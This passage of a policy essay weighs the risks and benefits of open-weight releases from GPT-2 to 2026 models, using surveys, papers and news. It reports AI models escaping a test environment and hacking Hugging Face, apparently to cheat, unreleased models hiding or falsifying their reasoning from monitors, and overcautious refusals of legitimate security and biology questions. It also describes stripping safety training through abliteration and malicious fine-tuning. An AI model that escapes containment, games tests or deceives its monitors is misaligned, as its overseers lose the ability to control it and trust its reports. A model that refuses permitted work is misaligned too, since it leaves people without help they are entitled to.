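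Large surveys of private servers measure the opportunity for misuse better than misuse itself. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day search, conducted with the security company Censys, for computers that ran Ollama and accepted requests from anyone on the internet. The search found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Llama was the most common family of models, ahead of Qwen 2 and Google's Gemma 2. The count combined different versions of Llama, so it doesn't show how many computers ran Llama 3.

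Most owners of these computers had probably just configured them badly. A criminal who found one could use it to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense. Nearly half of the computers could also call other software, which would let an attacker do more than produce text. SentinelOne did not report finding anyone doing either.

There was some evidence of bad intent among the owners. At least 201 of the computers, or about one in 870, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not see every computer's instructions. According to Reuters' report on the study (Carrier Management, 2026), the instructions were visible for about a quarter of the models. The researchers judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm, including fraud, hacking and child sexual abuse material.

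UpGuard (2025) found actual abuse on a much smaller scale. In March 2025 the security company looked for exposed servers running llama.cpp, another free program for running language models. There were about 400 at any one time, and 117 let strangers read what users had typed. Three of those hosted long erotic roleplays. UpGuard watched the two busiest for a day and counted 108 written scenarios, five of which sexually depicted fictional children aged 7 to 12.

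UpGuard listed the models on the three servers but did not say which two servers had produced this material. Judging by the models' names, one was built on Llama 3.3, one on Llama 2 and one on Qwen 2, so at least one of the two servers was using a model other than Llama 3. The case is good evidence that people use private models for material that hosted services try to block, and it also shows that the choice of model mattered little to them.

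In January 2026, Reuters asked Meta about a developer's responsibility for such abuse. A spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to the company's safety tools and its developer guide. The owners of the 201 computers had deliberately turned off such safeguards.

### How widely people used Llama 3

Meta reported more than 300 million downloads of all Llama models combined by July 2024 and one billion by March 2025. At most about 700 million of these came after it released Llama 3.1, and some of those were downloads of older versions. As with GPT-2, automated systems made an unknown share of the downloads, but a single download can also serve many people.

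The number of people using Meta's assistant, Meta AI, has even less to do with the published weights. *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'* (Hays, 2024) reports Meta's claim that the assistant had about 600 million monthly users. It was unclear how many were using it deliberately rather than just searching in an app that had it built in. Meta could have offered the assistant without publishing any weights, so the number of users is not evidence that the release was beneficial.

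Meta also commissioned a Linux Foundation study in 2025 on the benefits of open-source AI. The study reported that 89% of organisations using AI used some form of open-source AI. That figure covers models from many developers, so it doesn't measure what Llama 3 contributed.

SentinelOne's survey is more useful because Meta had no part in it. Llama ranked first among model families both by number of computers and by how often the researchers saw each family, so people were clearly running it as well as downloading it. But 40,694 of the computers had both Llama and Qwen 2 installed, so many of Llama's users evidently had an alternative.

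### Medicine, science and public services

Hospitals have a reason to want a model they can run themselves, because they can use it without sending patients' records to another company. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Thomas Buckley, Arjun Manrai and colleagues at Harvard Medical School tested the largest Llama 3.1 model on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It included the right diagnosis among its suggestions in 70% of them, compared with 64% for GPT-4.

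Chance could easily explain that difference of about four cases, so it is fair to conclude that the two models did about equally well. Llama also got 73% of 22 newer cases right, and it could not have memorised the answers because those cases came out after its training had ended. The study tested the models on written cases, not on the care of real patients. Researchers in Lausanne and at Yale have built a series of medical models called Meditron on successive versions of Llama, including Llama 3.

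Scientists have adapted Llama 3 to their own subjects. Tijmen de Haan, Yuan-Sen Ting and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version further on astronomy papers. Their model, AstroSage, scored 80.9% on a set of 4,425 astronomy questions, about the same as OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-4o. This is impressive for a model that can run on a good home computer, though answering exam questions is only a small part of an astronomer's work.

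In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. Other psychologists have questioned whether a model that predicts choices also explains how people think.

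There is less evidence on its use in public services. Clegg wrote that Deloitte, a consultancy, was bringing Llama-based tools to American agencies and charities working in education, energy and small business, but he did not report how many people the tools had helped. He also mentioned a translation service for 200 languages that Meta had developed with UNESCO. That service ran on No Language Left Behind, a different Meta model, so it isn't evidence of how Llama 3 was used.

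### Languages that other models served badly

Meta officially supported only eight languages in Llama 3.1, but anyone with the weights could train it on more. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, continued training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on text in Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Vietnamese and Tamil. Researchers in Tokyo did the same for Japanese. Both projects got a model suited to their own users for far less than training one from scratch would have cost.

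AI Singapore did not depend on Llama for long, and based later versions of its models on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. If Meta had withheld Llama 3, AI Singapore's researchers could probably have started from one of those families sooner, with somewhat worse results at first. If the availability of other models is a reason to discount CopyCop's use of Llama, it is also a reason to discount these benefits.

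### Research that needed the weights

Llama 3 became a common subject for the kind of research into models' inner workings that began on GPT-2. *Llama Scope*, a 2024 paper by Zhengfu He and colleagues, released 256 sparse autoencoders trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate patterns, many of which people can interpret. Other researchers could then study those patterns without training their own autoencoders.

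The 405-billion-parameter model gave researchers a rare chance to look inside a model close to the best of its day. Few universities could afford to run it, so the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, put it on shared computers and let outside researchers examine and change its internal calculations remotely.

Some of this research was directly relevant to safety. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, including Llama 3. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found one pattern that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

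This finding advanced the understanding of how shallow safety training can be, but it also gave people an easy way to remove that training. Programmers quickly turned the finding into a technique called abliteration, one of the methods Recorded Future mentions in its report on CopyCop. Fine-tuning could already remove safety training, so the paper probably added little danger, but the same experiment produced both a benefit and a harm from open weights.

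Other researchers looked for safeguards that would keep working after a model was published. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues removed dangerous knowledge from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained the model so that fine-tuning would not easily restore it. In later tests, researchers found ways around this protection. The Foundation for American Innovation objected to Meta's plans but acknowledged that Llama had let independent researchers work on alignment and interpretability.

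### Models built on Llama 3

The best-known models built on Llama 3 came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them, a process called distillation. It built two of them on Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and the other four on Qwen 2.5.

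The distilled models were much better at mathematics than the originals. The larger Llama version got 70.0% right on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school pupils, but a Qwen version with fewer than half as many parameters got 72.6%. The smaller Llama version got 50.4%, while a Qwen version with slightly fewer parameters got 55.5%. DeepSeek clearly did not need Llama. People who had already built their software around Llama gained the most, because they could switch to a stronger model with few changes.

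Meta's critics had worried that Llama would help Chinese developers. In this case, the Chinese developer DeepSeek improved an American model and released the result for anyone to use. Perhaps by oversight, it also broke the licence's rule that the names of such models must begin with "Llama", calling the larger one DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

American developers built on Llama 3 too. The Allen Institute for AI used Llama 3.1 to make Tülu 3, a set of models that it published with their post-training data and code. Meta had kept most of its own post-training data and code private. The chipmaker NVIDIA cut the 405-billion-parameter model to 253 billion parameters and trained it to reason better. For a few months in 2024, developers had no obvious substitute for the largest Llama as a starting point, until DeepSeek released the weights of V3 in December. V3 beat the largest Llama on most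 tests.

### What nobody can see once the weights are public

OpenAI found the Chinese monitoring tool only because its developers asked ChatGPT for help with their code. In another case from the same month, it linked a set of tweets to a set of web articles because the same people had used ChatGPT to write both. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it could not have made the connection "without our view of their use of AI". If those people had used Llama on their own computer for everything, nobody else would have seen how they were using it.

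SentinelOne compares published weights to ordinary software, which people can copy, change and build into systems the developer never sees. Download counts don't show how many people have the weights, because people can pass the files on.

Outsiders have learned about private use of Llama mostly through luck or carelessness. CopyCop forgot to delete its chatbot's remarks, and somebody obtained the GRU's documents. ChatBIT's developers published a paper. UpGuard could read the roleplays because the servers' owners had left a debugging feature on. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so SentinelOne could count only the people who had changed that setting. A competent criminal who kept the default would not appear in any of these sources.

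This makes the lack of evidence more reassuring about some harms than others. After a mass-casualty attack, investigators would seize computers and spend months working out how the attackers had prepared, so they would have a good chance of discovering whether a language model had helped. Nobody investigates a fake product review or an unsuccessful phishing email that thoroughly, so Llama 3 could have written millions of them without anyone finding out.

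Benefits are also hard to observe, since a company that uses Llama to sort its invoices has no reason to tell anyone. But hospitals, universities and Meta often publicise successful uses, while fraudsters try to hide theirs, so the public record probably omits a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

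## Later release decisions at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

After GPT-2, OpenAI went almost six years without publishing the weights of another language model. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service, and it later did the same with ChatGPT. In August 2025 it published two models called gpt-oss, the larger with about 120 billion parameters. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be harmful and measured how dangerous it became, a test Meta had not run on Llama 3.

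### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did not reduce its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and sets of expert questions, and in hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

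A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. On a test of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The altered copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

Wallace and colleagues cited Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of the usual practice of reporting how often the released model refused. That is a little unfair, since Meta used a version without refusal training in its phishing test.

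In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI set out two questions to answer before release: whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, as defined in OpenAI's own safety policy, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

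For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered copies with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. The biology copy scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, where it was one point ahead. The hacking copy also did worse than o3, and neither could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the hacking copy would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably be noticed.

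To answer the second question, OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The altered model was generally the best of the four at biology, but mostly by small margins. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, ran separate tests and put it about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk.

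The comparison may exaggerate the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models for harm, which would probably have raised their scores. But the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a determined attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did.

### The criticism of OpenAI's standard

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured the model against a moving baseline, used its own internal framework and had no outside oversight. The first objection applies mainly to OpenAI's second question, since a series of small steps can add up to a large one, as with the successively larger versions of GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning themselves, and said developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. The baseline has since risen a long way. Reflection compared its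 Beam model with Kimi K3, which is much stronger than any of the three models OpenAI used.

OpenAI's High threshold does not rise with each new release, which partly answers this objection. But OpenAI set the threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group decided whether the model had reached it. Outsiders ran some of the tests and commented on the work, but they had no power to stop the release. Petropoulos and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

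Even so, OpenAI had a much better basis for this decision than it had in 2019, when it never said what result would stop it from releasing GPT-2. With gpt-oss, OpenAI also assumed that the safeguards would fail. This was realistic, as people have since published hundreds of copies of the model with the refusals removed.

### Meta's closed year

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier he had presented openness as the safer option. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took the new wording as a sign that Meta might soon publish less.

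Meta kept publishing its models' weights for a while. But in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, a new model outside the Llama series, and kept the weights private. People could use it through Meta's assistant, and selected partners could connect their own software to it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this limited access made Muse Spark even more closed than rivals' paid models, which any programmer could use. Meta said it hoped to publish the weights of later versions.

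Meta resumed publishing weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics processor. Its licence, which Davison (2026) identifies as Apache 2.0 in *Meta launches open AI model*, allows almost any use. On 15 October Meta published the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, about twice that of the largest Llama 3. The model uses only 42 billion of them at a time and can run on two expensive desktop computers. Its licence is free for many developers but limits commercial use. Meta's turn away from open release therefore lasted for months and covered only some of its models.

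Business reasons explain more of this than safety does. Meta hoped from the start to publish later and presumably stronger versions of Muse Spark, which would be odd if it had kept the model private because it was too dangerous. The Next Web (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to keep its technical ideas from rivals that were trying to catch up. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, Zuckerberg said open releases would resume because Meta's new AI laboratory was now "up and running".

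Chinese open models had also become popular, and an analyst quoted in *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) saw "insatiable demand" for non-Chinese alternatives. In the essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg presented American open models as an answer to China. He also called it "inherently problematic" to argue that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe.

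Safety did affect how Meta published its models. In 2024 it had no written threshold for withholding a model. By October 2026 it had a framework with thresholds for the most severe risks, and it said Muse Spark Open had met them. It also gave the model extra safety training, but users can remove that, and when Meta tested the original Muse Spark without safeguards, it could not rule out a high risk in chemistry and biology. In the October announcement Meta gave no results for Muse Spark Open with the safeguards removed, and left the details to a model card and a fuller report that was still to come.

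### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public, even as a hosted service, because it was too good at hacking. Several of Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, including Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. An automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

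Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The attacker also needs an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't want. Anthropic reported a much larger improvement in this ability:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of up-to-date programs, from about 1,000 projects | 1 | 10 |
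| Known flaws reproduced, on the CyberGym test | 66.6% | 83.1% |

Most of this evidence came from the company that wanted to sell the model. But maintainers can check a specific flaw in OpenBSD or FFmpeg, whereas nobody could check the misuses OpenAI imagined in 2019. Some outsiders had also noticed a change in AI tools generally. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written reports of flaws had been obviously wrong for months and had then suddenly become good. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but he expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted.

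The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence that the model was better at finding flaws in practice was less clear. Anthropic's figures similarly show a far bigger gain on the Firefox exploits than on CyberGym. A jump in exploitation alone would still be a reason for caution, because criminals can start from flaws that other people have found and software owners haven't yet repaired.

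### What defenders did with the delay

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined as named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others got access to check important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model before widely releasing any model of this class.

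The general release came about two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. That kind of safeguard works only on the developer's own servers. It also inconvenienced ordinary users. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that Fable quickly seized up when he asked it a biology question.

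| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger at the announcement | Writing samples and language test scores, with no test of misuse | Named flaws in real software and counts of working exploits |
| Early access for defenders | A few research partners, from May | More than 50 organisations, from the start |
| Time until general release | Nine months | Two months, for a similar model |
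| Work done in that time | Studies of readers, detectors and online forums | Finding and repairing software flaws |
| What the public received | The weights | Hosted access with safeguards |

The biggest difference from 2019 is that defenders could use the time to fix software flaws. EFF had objected in 2019 that nobody can issue a fix for believable fake news. Each flaw that a Glasswing partner repaired became useless against everyone who installed the update, however good the attackers' models later became. A few months' delay was therefore more useful in 2026 than in 2019, when OpenAI mostly used the time to learn about the problem.

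However, a repair protects only people who install it, and a stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Two months was also a short time for this work. Anthropic could end the restriction so soon because its safeguards would remain in place, unlike those on a published model.

### How long withholding can work now

A developer that withholds a model gains only the time until someone else offers a similar one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay for models whose weights anyone can download. For each one, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability.

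On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. It was 93 days behind a Claude model that had reached the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched Fable 5 and was 177 days behind. Meta's claim to have the most capable American open-weight model had lasted less than seven weeks.

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap for hacking. If that gap applies to Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills by about October or November 2026, counting from April, or by December or January, counting from the release of Fable 5.

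Withholding a model now delays access to a comparable one by about as long as it did in 2019. Shevlane estimated that malicious users then waited four to seven months for something like the full GPT-2. Training a leading model has become far too expensive for students using free computing, but several well-funded companies now publish weights as a matter of policy. Raschka's gaps start when a closed model becomes available to the public. They probably understate the delay from a laboratory's first success, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

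In Raschka's figures, the largest version of Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed models at its release. Mowshowitz had felt safe because people had used GPT-4 for sixteen months, but on this index Llama had caught up with a much more recent model. If benchmark scores are a good guide to danger, there was less experience to rely on than he thought.

Hosting a model can also help rivals catch up, even though its weights stay private, because they can distil it by training their own models on its answers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic accused others of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale, and in October introduced technical measures to make it harder. Keeping Mythos Preview to a small group gave Anthropic some protection, because outsiders could not distil a model they could not use. Anthropic lost that protection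 when it released Fable 5.

### Attackers with cheap models

In July 2026 security experts told CyberScoop that low-level criminals would be among the biggest beneficiaries of open models, because they had lacked the skill or money for serious attacks. Reports of AI-assisted attacks increased that autumn, and on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

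The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. People had made a similar prediction about GPT-2, warning that it could produce fake comments, a familiar problem, in bulk. Familiar attacks can still do damage because many organisations have not taken ordinary precautions, and an attacker can now target all of them at little expense.

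This is stronger evidence against open weights than anything in the record of Llama 3, but it also counts against closed models, because some of the attackers used them through resold accounts. More of them might have done so if nobody had published weights, although developers can at least find and close such accounts. The agency's description also doesn't show that criminals had Mythos-level hacking ability, since attacks that ordinary precautions can stop don't require it.

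### The open-weight dispute of 2026

Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, set off an argument in Washington in July by nearly matching the best American models. American officials accused Chinese companies of copying those models through distillation, and some reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who worried about regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules might mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

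On 24 July, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged the government not to restrict open models too soon. It conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates its own dangers. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies among the signers. Meta signed, and Google and OpenAI joined a few days later.

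Anthropic did not, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disagreed with the letter mainly on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years.

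Both sides had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Nvidia sells more chips when more models exist, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that only they have. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit this pattern well, though the company had published gpt-oss and told Axios that progress in China was "not an argument against openness". These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't show whether wide access helps defenders.

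An incident that month supported arguments both for and against publishing model weights. OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. This was a real case of what Howard and Zellers had predicted in 2019, that defenders would need models of their own. But the attack also showed what people could do with models like OpenAI's if a developer published the weights.

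Alexander thought open models would probably become too dangerous eventually, but saw little point in campaigning against them yet. He expected governments to do almost nothing until the first serious incident and then to act at once, and he thought early attacks would be small enough to make this delay tolerable. The main weakness in this argument, as he recognised, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one becomes possible.

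The US government did not impose a ban. Zhou reports that as of October it had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist either, and that American restrictions were narrower, such as limits on what public bodies can buy. Policy on open weights in general remained close to what NTIA had recommended in 2024, but the best open models had become far more capable since then.

### Models that laboratories may never release

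By November 2026, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that even hosted access would be safe for the next models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees thought these models should stay inside the companies, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

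The sources told Mills that the newest models were hard to control even in internal tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI had worried about what people would do with the model. Axios did not name the sources or say what share of the staff agreed with them. But the models' abilities were already public knowledge, since an unreleased version of Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

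OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, but added that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, because it came from unreleased models. The full GPT-2 could do no harm while OpenAI kept it private, because it only continued text that staff typed in. The models of 2026 can run programs and use networks, so a laboratory still has to control a model it withholds.

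## What the outcomes can show about whether the decisions were right

Nobody has traced serious harm to GPT-2, and most of the known misuse of Llama 3 would have been possible with another model. This does not prove that the warnings were wrong, as some people conclude, because misuse can go unnoticed and a warning about a small chance of harm can be justified even if no harm follows. Likewise, a propagandist's use of Llama 3 does not prove that the release did harm, because he might have managed just as well without it.

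### What a release adds to existing risks

The fullest method for working out marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from computer security and published it two months before the first Llama 3 models came out. Their 25 authors included people from Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in the answer. The method has six steps:

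1. Describe the threat precisely, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found gaps in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, but they did not conclude that the six were wrong.

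| Step | GPT-2 and spam | Llama 3 and influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Small-time spammers vary their messages to get past filters | A state-backed network fills fake news sites with text |
| Harm without the model | Spammers already send huge numbers of template messages | The network already used hosted AI |
| Existing defences | Spam filters | AI companies close accounts, and social media sites remove posts |
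| Evidence of added harm | Forum talk, but no working code | Probable use by CopyCop, though few people noticed the articles |
| Ease of new defences | Fairly easy, since email companies can update their filters | Hard to stop the writing, easier to limit its spread |
| Main uncertainty | How soon models would become reliable | How many careful users escaped notice |

At these steps, GPT-2 added little to the risk of spam. A spammer in 2019 could already send a template to millions of people for almost nothing, and GPT-2 needed so much supervision that using it would have made each message more expensive. Filters can also check who sent a message, and rewording the message does not change the sender.

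In its November 2019 announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI itself identified the main uncertainty when it predicted that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. It also admitted that publishing its detector would help people evade detection.

The prediction about reliability was right. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by two universities and the security company Barracuda Networks. The study estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025, and that 14% of business email compromise attacks, a type of fraud aimed at companies, showed signs of AI. But spammers were mostly using AI to correct their spelling and grammar, and their tactics had hardly changed. Much of the spam would probably have gone out anyway, so the 51% figure is weak evidence of added harm. The study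 also can't show whether anyone used GPT-2, because the researchers assumed that people had written all the email sent before ChatGPT.

The answer for Llama 3 depends on what its release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues recommend comparing an open release with both a more restricted release and existing technology. For CopyCop, Llama had a real advantage over hosted models but almost none over the other open models of 2024.

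Comparing Llama 3 with other open models is the right way to judge Meta's decision alone, but comparing open models with hosted ones is a better way to judge whether developers in general should publish weights. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba could each correctly argue that its own model adds little because the other two publish theirs, but together their releases still give CopyCop a model to use.

Writing probably wasn't what limited influence operations. According to Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, many people had expected disinformation to make open models unacceptable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but disinformation "had different bottlenecks". CopyCop, for example, struggled most to get anyone to read its articles. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that by April 2025 OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation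 as a critical risk.

A low marginal risk does not settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI's list of GPT-2's dangers missed some, including low-grade articles written for advertising money.

### How much to learn from silence

Suppose a release has a 20% chance of leading to serious misuse, and outsiders would notice that misuse half the time. Out of 100 such releases, 20 would lead to serious misuse, and outsiders would notice it in 10 of those. The other 90 would look harmless, but 10 of them would also have led to serious misuse. If no misuse is reported after a release, the chance that serious misuse took place therefore falls from 20% to 10 in 90, or about 11%.

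In general, if *p* is the original chance of misuse and *d* is the chance of noticing it, the new estimate is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). This assumes that nobody reports misuse that did not happen. Starting from 20%, the result depends heavily on how visible the misuse is:

| Chance of noticing the misuse | Estimate after seeing none | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | Fake reviews written on a private computer |
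| 50% | 11% | A large propaganda campaign |
| 95% | 1% | An attack that kills many people |

The examples are guesses, but the order is fairly safe.

One release with no observed serious misuse is also weak evidence about whether the warning was sound. Suppose one person puts the chance of serious misuse at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. If outsiders would notice such misuse half the time, the first person expects a 90% chance of seeing none, and the sceptic expects a 99% chance. Seeing none is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if the sceptic is right as it is if the first person is right. It would take about 24 such releases of similar models to favour the sceptic by ten to one.

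GPT-2 and Llama 3 are only two models, and they aren't very similar. OpenAI also never put a probability on its warnings about GPT-2, so nobody can score those warnings this way.

### What a delay is worth

A delay is worth the harm it prevents plus the value of any preparation, minus the benefits people miss and the cost of any copying it provokes:

**Value of delay = (monthly harm × months bought) + preparation − (monthly benefit × months of delay) − copying provoked**

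Withholding a model delays public access only until people can get a similar one elsewhere. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nearly nine months, but the public went without a similar model for only about six, because the Brown students published their copy in late August. Any preparation during that time counts as a benefit of the delay only if it would not have happened otherwise.

The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. They are for a case in which legitimate users still need the original model after a copy appears, as researchers studying GPT-2 itself did.

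| | Weak model | Dangerous model | Dangerous model, copied after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 100 × 6 = 600 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Preparation | 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Benefits missed | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 20 × 9 = 180 | 20 × 9 = 180 |
| Copying provoked | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| **Value of delay** | **−0.7** | **+570** | **−80** |

With the weak model, the result is close to zero and depends mostly on how much the preparation was worth. If it were worth 2 instead of 1, the delay would have been worthwhile. GPT-2's case is roughly like this. The partner research OpenAI described in August 2019 included methods for measuring GPT-2's biases and a study of whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model. This work was useful, but researchers could have done much of it after a full release.

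With the dangerous model, the delay is clearly worthwhile unless someone else soon publishes a similar one. In the last column, the developer prevents one month of harm but makes its users wait nine months. If the developer published its own model when the similar model appeared, the benefits missed would fall from 180 to 20 and the delay would be worth +80. A developer should therefore be ready to end a delay early. In autumn 2019, OpenAI kept to its schedule even though similar models were available.

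The harm from provoked copying is the hardest to attribute to a particular decision. Clark blamed the slow release for some of the copies of GPT-2, but the blogger dynomight argues that demonstrations matter more than secret details. Once a laboratory shows that a model can do something impressive, rivals know that the investment will pay off and may work out how to build one themselves.

If that is right, staying silent about GPT-2 would have led to less copying but would also have lost most of the benefit of preparing.

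### An estimate for biological weapons

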